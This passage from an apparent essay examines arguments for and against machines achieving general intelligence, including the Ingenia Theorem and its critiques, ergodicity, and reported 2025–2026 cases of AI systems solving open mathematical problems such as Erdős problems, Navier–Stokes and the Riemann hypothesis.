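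Landgrebe and Smith make this point, and add that the theorem applies only to a fixed function. An engineer's answer to "Will this valve hold?" may change overnight because of something she read. This matters less for whether a program exists, since its input can be her whole history, as in the finiteness argument. But it is a serious problem for training, because no two people have the same history and no person's history repeats.

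### Why examples are not enough

Suppose a valve can have or lack each of three features, which makes eight possible designs. An engineer has tested six of them and wants to predict whether the other two will leak. The last two tests could turn out in four ways, all consistent with her results so far. Whatever she predicts, she will be right about both designs in one case, about one design in two cases, and about neither in one case. Averaged over the four cases, she gets half of her predictions right, which is what she would expect from tossing a coin.

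The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, generalise this example. Every learning method does equally well on unseen cases when its performance is averaged over all possible functions. By this measure, a method that expects similar valves to behave similarly does no better than one that expects them to behave differently.

Learning is still possible in practice despite the theorems, because the functions people want to learn are not a random selection from all possible functions. Nearly all possible functions are as patternless as a record of coin tosses, but in the real world, similar valves usually behave similarly. A method built on that assumption will therefore do well. Such a built-in preference for some generalisations over others is called an inductive bias, and every learning method needs one that suits its problem.

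*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives convolutional neural networks as an example. These networks look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, so one that learns to recognise an edge in the top left corner can recognise the same edge in the bottom right corner without further examples. This bias is useful for photographs, in which objects can appear anywhere, but it would be a bad one for a bank statement, where the same digit means different things in different columns.

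Guerzhoy notes that for any particular computable function there is some model that learns it well. A bias suited to human thought may therefore exist without anyone ever finding it. He knows of no proof that people can't find it, but van Rooij and her colleagues claim to have one.

### The Ingenia Theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation, which implies that some program behaves as people do. They then set out to prove that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable, even under much better conditions than any real engineer has.

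They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who faces a problem they call AI-by-Learning:

- A situation, s, is a string of n binary digits, and a behaviour is a string of some other fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours. For each situation, B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in it.
- Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution, D, of situations paired with what people do in them.
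- Ingenia has to find a program, A, no longer than K bits. With probability at least δ(n), the program must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something a person might do, in a situation drawn at random from D. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random would be one of these. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, the fraction is 1%.

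The program only has to do slightly better than this. The quantities δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. For instance, if n is 100 and d is 2, both can be one in 10,000. Ingenia would then succeed if just one attempt in 10,000 produced a program that is right 1.01% of the time instead of 1%.

Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias. Ingenia can use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists. The program may also be quick to run, so the difficulty does not come from running it.

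Their proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies pairs consisting of a string of n bits and a label, which is either 0 or 1, and guarantees that one of two things is true:

- some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts the label correctly; or
- no program of at most k bits predicts it with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

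The second quantity is barely more than a half. If c is 0.5 and n is 10,000, the excess is 1/2¹⁰⁰. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that deciding which of the two cases holds is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even though the cases are so different.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance:

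1. Suppose a learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning in a polynomial number of steps.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give its pairs to M, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M many times, because each run may have only a small chance of success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 runs on average, 50,000 runs will almost certainly include a success.
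4. Test each program that M produces on new pairs, and keep the best one.
5. If the best program does clearly better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program does better than chance.

If a perfect program exists, M should eventually find a program that beats guessing. If no program can beat guessing, M cannot find one. The answer is therefore very probably right in both cases, and the five steps together take only polynomial time. But this would be a fast method for an NP-hard problem, and nearly all specialists believe that no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M does not exist, and call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

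An intractable problem can still be manageable when n is small, but van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning to handle situations as complex as those people face would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They therefore regard any system engineers could build in the next few decades as a "decoy", which may look human-like but goes wrong in an enormous number of situations. They also argue that engineers could not avoid the problem by modelling abilities such as language and planning separately. If engineers could quickly build and combine such models, they would have a fast method for the whole problem, which would contradict its intractability.

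### Does the proof apply to human behaviour?

Guerzhoy objects that D changes its meaning during the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of what people do. In the proof, it can be any distribution that a computer can sample in a polynomial number of steps. Step 2 gives M the data from a case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and nobody has shown that such data resemble human behaviour. M might learn well from examples of what people do and fail completely on the data in the proof, so the contradiction does not follow.

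According to Guerzhoy, the proof shows that no fast method can learn from every distribution of this kind. He notes that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn.

To show that something must be wrong, he applies the same proof to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The proof doesn't depend on any fact about people, so the same steps would apply if we replaced human behaviour with the correct category for each photograph. It would then follow that learning to classify the photographs is intractable. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network to do it.

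Guerzhoy concedes a remote possibility that ImageNet is intractable and the network succeeded anyway. He therefore gives an even simpler task, learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program could learn this from a modest number of examples, yet the same reasoning would imply that it is intractable.

NP-hardness applies to a problem in general, and some cases of it may be easy. The conference problem is NP-complete, but if none of the 400 philosophers objects to any of the others, the organisers can invite any 100. The online post *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that people can often use a regularity in the particular case, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem.

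Human behaviour is highly regular. Chess players, for example, almost never make illegal moves. Guerzhoy thinks a valid proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that behaviour with this structure is hard to learn. It would also have to deal with learning methods whose biases suit that structure.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes data that no program could learn from. For example, a clerk can encode each message by adding a new secret list of random digits to it, so nobody could learn to predict the coded messages from the originals. Guerzhoy replies that this is not a natural learning problem if the secret digits are missing from the data. Another person couldn't predict the coded messages either, so a program wouldn't need to predict them to match people. If the data did include the digits and the clerk's working,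 the task might be easy. He also doubts that people can carry out every possible algorithm in their heads. He thinks a learner would very probably succeed if the data included examples of program code for the algorithms they do carry out.

Van Rooij and colleagues described their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they had made the task easier for Ingenia. But they also made it harder in one way, by requiring the method to work for distributions that have nothing to do with people, so Guerzhoy concludes that the result is not a lower bound.

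He reports that van Rooij and her colleagues stress that D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. This does not answer his objection, because a computer can quickly produce strings that no person would ever write, or labels made by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to recover it.

Van Rooij and Guest have continued to rely on the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. The preprint says that the sun would die before anyone created AGI through machine learning, and that machine learning would never give a tractable account of abilities such as reasoning and planning. The published version says only that there is no good reason to expect such an account. Neither version discusses the difference between human behaviour and an arbitrary distribution.

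Children are also evidence that some method could learn human-like behaviour in a reasonable time. A child who grows up among people learns to behave like one in about twenty years, from a limited number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that a child starts with a human brain, and so with biases that took evolution an extremely long time to produce. This is true, so children are not evidence that engineers can find suitable biases. But children do show that the problem is manageable for a learner who has such biases, and the Ingenia Theorem would rule this out if it applied to human behaviour.

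Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues were right to object to treating "possible in principle" as if it meant "bound to happen soon".

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

Landgrebe and Smith reach an even stronger conclusion by a different route. They think that no machine will ever achieve AGI, and that faster computers would make no difference. In outline, they argue as follows:

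1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a human body in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system, either by writing one or by training one.
4. Therefore no program can reproduce the behaviour that the system generates.

They define a complex system as one that evolves, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context, and has no fixed set of possible states. They don't think thought involves anything non-physical. They consider the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle an unsupported conjecture, but their argument doesn't require it to be false. They claim that even if a computer could simulate a brain given the equations and the starting conditions, nobody could ever obtain these.

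The formal part of their argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one very long run is the same as the average over all possible runs at a single moment. Throwing a die is ergodic because the average will be about 3.5 whether one person throws a die 6,000 times or 6,000 people each throw a die once.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of gamblers would grow by 5% a round. But a single gambler who gets one head and one tail ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times her starting wealth. Over a long run with roughly equal numbers of heads and tails, she loses about 5% a round, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949.

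| Rounds | Average wealth over all possible outcomes | Wealth with equal numbers of heads and tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

The average is so high after 100 rounds because a few extremely lucky gamblers have become very rich. Only about one in seven of the whole group has more than she started with. Someone who knew only the group's average would be badly wrong about what was likely to happen to any one person.

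Training a machine learning program reduces its average error on a set of examples. A low average error reliably predicts future performance only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so future cases will always include some that the examples did not represent. If they are right, a low error in training does not guarantee that the program will perform well on future cases.

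### What non-ergodicity leaves open

A program could simulate the gamble in a few lines of code, even though the gamble is non-ergodic. It could also learn the rule from a single gambler's records, because only her wealth is non-ergodic. The number that multiplies her wealth in each round is ergodic, since its average over a thousand rounds for one gambler is about the same as its average over a thousand gamblers in one round. From the multipliers, the program will soon find that each is either 1.5 or 0.6, and that each value occurs about half the time.

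Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple, and deny that it generalises to real complex systems, which they think lack the necessary recurring patterns. Their argument therefore depends on the absence of such patterns, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish. They accept that language models have learned to produce mostly correct syntax, so at least some human behaviour has patterns a program can learn. New situations can also contain familiar patterns. An engineer who knows that cracks tend to start at sharp corners can apply this to a valve unlike any seen before.

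Learning may still succeed without a guarantee. People have no guarantee either, since they learn from a limited past and act in a future that differs from it. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they regard this ability as intelligence. Since they are materialists, they must accept that at least one kind of physical system can do this. They therefore need a reason why a trained program could not, other than that the future differs from the past.

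They also point out that simulating a brain would require the exact starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of its surroundings, which nobody could measure. This matters only if a simulation needs that level of detail, and most of the experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop expected that modelling nerve cells and some of their chemistry would be enough. If the experts were wrong, this would be a strong objection to copying brains.

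Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation would follow only one of the paths the brain might have taken, and would not predict what an open environment will do. This is true, but the universality argument requires only that a simulated engineer respond to events about as well as the real one, who cannot predict everything either.

### Having an ability without having a model of it

A machine can have an ability even if nobody has modelled the system that originally had it. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly, although its designers knew very little about how a clerk's brain multiplies. Similarly, AlphaGo's programmers had no model of a Go champion's brain. So even if nobody can fully model the brain, it doesn't follow that no machine can have the brain's abilities.

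Landgrebe and Smith could answer that invention lacks the explicit rules of arithmetic and Go, which let a mathematical model of the task replace a model of the person. An engineer designing a valve may have to notice a problem that nobody has described, in a world that keeps changing.

Evolution is a better counterexample, because it produced brains that can do this. Genes varied at random, and those that helped animals survive and reproduce became more common. Nobody wrote equations for a nervous system, measured the state of its particles or listed the situations it would face. So a process can produce general intelligence in a complex and changing world without containing a model of either the intelligence or the world.

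Landgrebe and Smith can fairly reply that evolution produced living organisms, not computer programs, so it does not show that a digital computer could be intelligent. But it does show that intelligence can arise without anyone having a model of it. If a brain's behaviour would be computable once its equations were known, a program with the same behaviour exists whether or not anybody knows the equations. The remaining question is whether a search could find that program, or another with the same abilities.

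They deny that training could find such a program, because they doubt that mathematicians or optimisation methods will ever produce a model that covers a whole complex system. They also say that much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious, and that nobody could collect training data for it. That may be a good objection to training a program only on text, but it is weaker against a machine that learns by trying things out, as a child learns how hard to turn a tap without seeing a record of the forces involved.

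### Evolution as a search

In 1950 Turing proposed building a machine with a mind like a child's and then educating it. He compared the design of the child machine to what a child inherits, changes in the design to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped that this process would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who found a weakness could think of a change likely to correct it instead of relying on random mutations.

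The information in the human genome would fit into about 750 megabytes, since it has about three billion letters and each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record. This is far less than the upper estimates Turing quoted for the storage capacity of an adult brain, because a person acquires a great deal by learning. The genome needs a living cell to read it, so the figure is not the full size of a recipe for a person. Still, it suggests that the biases that enable a child to learn are compact enough for a computer to store many times over. Even a small program can be hard to find, though, as the running time of Levin's search shows.

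Evolution found such a recipe without foresight. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom warned that inferring from this that engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do at least as well ignores a selection effect. However rarely evolution produces intelligent beings, anyone who asks how it happened must belong to a species for which it did.

The fact that evolution produced intelligent life on Earth doesn't tell us directly whether it was likely to succeed or whether our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one in a billion billion suitable planets. If the universe has enough planets, there will still be some intelligent beings, and nearly all who study their own history will find that evolution succeeded within a few billion years, just as they would if it succeeded on one planet in ten. But if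 the odds are one in a billion billion, engineers who tried to repeat the process in a computer might have to run it a billion billion times.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. On one view, our existence is evidence for theories on which there are more beings like us, which would favour the idea that intelligence evolves easily. On another view, we should compare theories only by what a typical observer would see if each were true, and then our existence gives us little reason to prefer one theory to another. The evolutionary argument is much stronger on the first view.

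Some evidence is less vulnerable to this selection effect. Crows and octopuses can solve quite difficult problems, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, long before any of them had large brains. People could have existed and asked these questions even if every bird and octopus had been stupid. Considerable intelligence evolved more than once, which suggests that it doesn't require great luck once animals with simple nervous systems exist. But we can infer little from this about how likely such animals were to evolve in the first place, or how likely the later step was from solving problems to inventing valves and proving theorems, which only our lineage is known to have taken.

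Engineers do not have to repeat every step of evolution, however. Evolution had to produce cells, nerves and muscles before it could produce a brain, while engineers start with computers and an enormous written record of what brains have done. Even if our ancestors needed extraordinary luck to become intelligent, engineers would need the same luck only for the parts of the design that they could neither work out themselves nor learn from what brains have done.

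## What have machines invented so far, and what does that show?

The search for inventive programs has already produced results. If a program has invented something, then an inventive program is possible, feasible and findable. One genuine case is enough to refute the claim that machines can never originate anything, but it does not show that machines can invent everything people can, because other inventions may need abilities that the program lacks.

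To judge a case of machine invention, we need to know what was new, who posed the problem, and who checked the answer. We also need to know how many attempts the machine made, what they cost, and how much people helped. Most of the cases where we know these things come from mathematics, largely because a computer can check a proof.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs through a process similar to evolution. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system makes further changes to the versions that score well.

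One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to multiply two tables of numbers, each with four rows and four columns, using as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. The usual method takes 64. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. That method used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, but mathematicians found a version without them within weeks. Saving one multiplication is worthwhile because a computer can divide a huge table into sixteen blocks and use the same method on the blocks.

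The method was new, but people had posed the problem and written the test. The test was unusually easy to write because a computer can count multiplications and check the algebra.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Some are central to branches of mathematics, and others were almost forgotten until Thomas Bloom began listing them all on a website in 2023. Language models have since solved some of the problems, but it is hard to tell from the announcements how capable the models are. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose how much computing they used or how much mathematicians guided the model.

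Adamczewski, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom designed a test without these weaknesses. Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and that would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The models had mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access or human guidance.

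Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Astra also solved a third problem during the run, but that solution cost $405, so it did not count.

Astra then had further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000.

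| Question | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| If no two groups chosen from n whole numbers have the same total, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Can an infinite network be as close as we like to needing only two colours, yet need infinitely many? | No, three are enough if it is close enough | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
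| If we add every pair from a set of n whole numbers, does the number of primes that divide the sums grow faster than log n? | Yes, at least as fast as √n | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| For every fraction a from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable pattern that a network of n points can avoid only if it has at most about nᵃ links? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

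(In the second question, linked points must have different colours.)

The first question, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", is how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if every group of them has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Repeated doubling from 1 makes the largest number half of 2ⁿ, and the best previous method reduced this to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture that the largest number must always be at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ.

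People posed these problems, translated them into Lean or checked the translations, and built the software around the model. As far as anyone knows, they did not supply any of the solutions. This is strong evidence against the view that a computer can only give back what somebody put in.

Astra failed on 66 of the 68 problems within the budget. These failures matter for estimating how likely a machine is to solve the next problem, but they don't weaken the evidence that a machine can sometimes solve such problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls earlier results of this kind an "existence proof". Unlike the lookup table in the finiteness argument, Astra is a program that people have built and run.

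The scores may also understate what the models can do, because translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. For example, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 with an 18-page proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it also had to include a proof of an advanced result that the original proof could cite.

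Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. We can't work out a success rate from a collection of proofs unless we also know how many attempts failed.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a flow that starts smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution.

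In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, moving faster and faster as it shrinks. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company obtained the proof:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. They set groups of agents, which were copies of the model that could run code and exchange messages, to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others.
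2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours.
3. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the solution to the related one.
4. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then used another program to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the others.
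5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents had started.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) puts the computing cost at millions of dollars. It also quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that he and his colleagues had not expected the model to solve any of the six open Millennium problems.

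Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it. The mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans" but could help the field after serious rewriting.

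OpenAI's staff chose which problem to concentrate on and used prompts to pass ideas from one group of agents to another. But those ideas came from the agents' own work, so by OpenAI's account the machine still did most of the mathematics.

Two outside mathematicians raised a more serious question about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems. They had used OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and their sessions contained drafts of their work. The rumour that OpenAI's staff heard was about these two, although they had actually solved a version of the problem without viscosity. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. In a statement that The Pioneer quotes, he said he did not get an answer and was not accusing anyone.

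OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that this makes it unclear whether researchers can safely use such tools for unpublished discoveries.

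It also makes the case harder to interpret. The model would deserve less credit if its training data had supplied the key step, just as the girl who compared sleep to knitting would deserve less if someone else had given her the comparison. Outsiders would have to examine the data to find out whether it contained that step.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger claim, that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. The proof depends on a numerical certificate, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that they had not yet released it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked the claim.

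### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the standard formula gives about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that such estimates are always about as accurate as possible. Formally, it states where the zeta function can equal zero.

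Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's library of definitions and proofs.) Their members had checked that:

- Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined;
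- the code compiles without errors, as dozens of people had found;
- the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent tools; and
- several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof covers an extension of the hypothesis to a family of related functions, but not the broadest versions that mathematicians have proposed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs.

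The result is therefore about as certain as any in mathematics, although hardly anyone understands it. In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and that nobody yet fully understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

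Alpöge and Claude did this work together. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude suggested how long to make the argument's chain of theta lifts, which are mathematical transformations. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered some of the mathematics and warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

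Alpöge probably did not supply the parts of the proof that he could not fully explain. Claude evidently contributed important mathematics, but the proof does not show that Claude could have found it alone.

Hours later, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without using AI. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, and Understanding AI reports that they are still checking it. If it is correct, a person could also prove the hypothesis without AI, but the proof by Alpöge and Claude would still be new.

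### Who is the inventor?

No inventor starts from nothing. An engineer who designs a valve has learned from teachers, books and colleagues, and her employer may have told her what to design. We still credit her with the invention if she had the idea that made it work. By this standard, a machine can invent something even if people posed the problem and wrote the text it learned from.

This standard is easiest to apply when the conditions are public. The five Erdős solutions are less famous than the two Millennium results, but they are better evidence of what a machine can do without help, because Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems in advance and nobody steered the model. For Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, we depend much more on the participants' own accounts.

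Courts have also considered whether a machine can be an inventor, but only as a legal question. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. A US federal appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 both held that only a human being can be an inventor under their countries' patent laws. South Africa had granted him a patent in 2021, after checking only the formalities. None of these decisions shows whether DABUS thought of the container or the light, since the courts would have had to rule the same way even if it obviously had.

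### Were the answers in the training data?

Landgrebe and Smith, who think that machines will never achieve AGI, argue that high scores on standard tests are poor evidence of ability. A language model's training text may include the test questions and answers, so the model can reproduce an answer without working it out.

Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs. The best models scored nearly 80%, but in February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting the results. Its staff had examined 138 tasks that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. On a newer test using private code, leading models scored only about 23%, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks were also longer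 and harder.

Multiple-choice tests provide even more direct evidence. When researchers hid one of the wrong options in a question, some commercial models could guess what it was. It is hard to see how they could have done this unless the question was in their training data.

The simplest form of this objection doesn't apply to open problems, because a model cannot memorise a solution that nobody has found. As of October 2026, Epoch AI had tested the 68 problems only on models whose training data ended in June or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the problems.

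But people can be wrong about which problems are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had actually found solutions that mathematicians had already published and that Bloom did not know about. The same mistake is less likely with the 68 problems, because mathematicians have studied most of them closely in recent decades.

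A model may also have read every method that a new solution needs, even if nobody had combined them before. Adamczewski and Bloom say that combining known techniques can be legitimate research, and that open problems are often solved this way. Mathematicians also rely on methods they have read about, so this kind of contamination does not show that the model invented nothing.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed tests don't prove that machines lack an ability. They predict that tests with constantly renewed material would show that machines cannot cope with text missing from their training. The Erdős results count against this prediction, at least for mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, and that their argument is mainly about the changing world outside it. The results don't apply to that part of their argument.

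### New concepts or new uses for old ones?

Asvin G., who distinguished searching within a fixed vocabulary from adding to it, wrote before the results of May to November 2026. He thought that systems such as AlphaGo and large language models worked on problems using concepts fixed by their training. They could not yet create a new concept while solving a problem, as he thought Euler did with the bridges of Königsberg. He also wrote that they could not yet prove deep theorems. The claim about theorems is now out of date, but it is harder to tell whether the claim about new concepts is.

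One of Astra's proofs is short enough to examine. A tree is a connected network with no loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain every tree with k points. For example, a network with 10 points and 11 links must contain both four-point trees. One is four points linked in a row, and the other is one point linked to three others.

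In outline, Astra's proof works like this:

1. List the points of the network in every possible order.
2. In each order, count the points that are linked to the first one, and add up these counts. The total depends only on the number of points and links.
3. Show that if some tree with k points is missing from the network, the total cannot be more than a certain limit.
4. If there are more than (k − 2)n/2 links, the total exceeds this limit, so no such tree can be missing.

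Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Comparing two calculations of the same total is a standard method, but mathematicians had spent more than sixty years on the problem without finding the right total to calculate. Astra's choice of total, like the colouring of the chessboard, introduces a quantity that the question does not mention and that settles the answer. It is too early to know whether this quantity will also help with other problems and suggest new questions, as Asvin G. expects a good concept to do.

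In another case, a person seems to have supplied the clearer concept. Astra found a correct proof that answered Erdős's question about groups with different totals by constructing tables of numbers with special properties. While trying to understand the proof, the mathematician Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regularly spaced arrangements of points, and found this more natural.

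Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used an existing branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. In Boden's terms, this looks more like combining ideas than transforming a framework, although many important human discoveries also connect existing ideas in new ways.

The Riemann hypothesis should be a more demanding test. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect solving them to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Claude's important idea came while it was combining existing methods, which suggests a new connection. But according to Understanding AI, the proof is so long and unpolished that nobody can yet say whether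 it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft explaining the proof's methods, which mathematicians will need time to work through.

People posed all of the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that mathematicians admired Erdős as much for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right intermediate statements in his own work is often much harder than proving them. A machine that produces a long proof must have found some such statements. But deciding which question is worth asking is a different ability, and these results are not evidence that machines have it.

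## Can the argument predict whether or when machines will invent as people do?

Machines have now solved important problems that people chose for them. The universality argument can't predict whether machines will ever do everything inventors do, including choosing the problem, because it has no premise about the future. The argument would be just as good if somebody wrote a program that could do all this next year, in 300 years or never. People who agreed that such a program was possible have therefore made very different forecasts.

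### Forecasts by people who thought it possible

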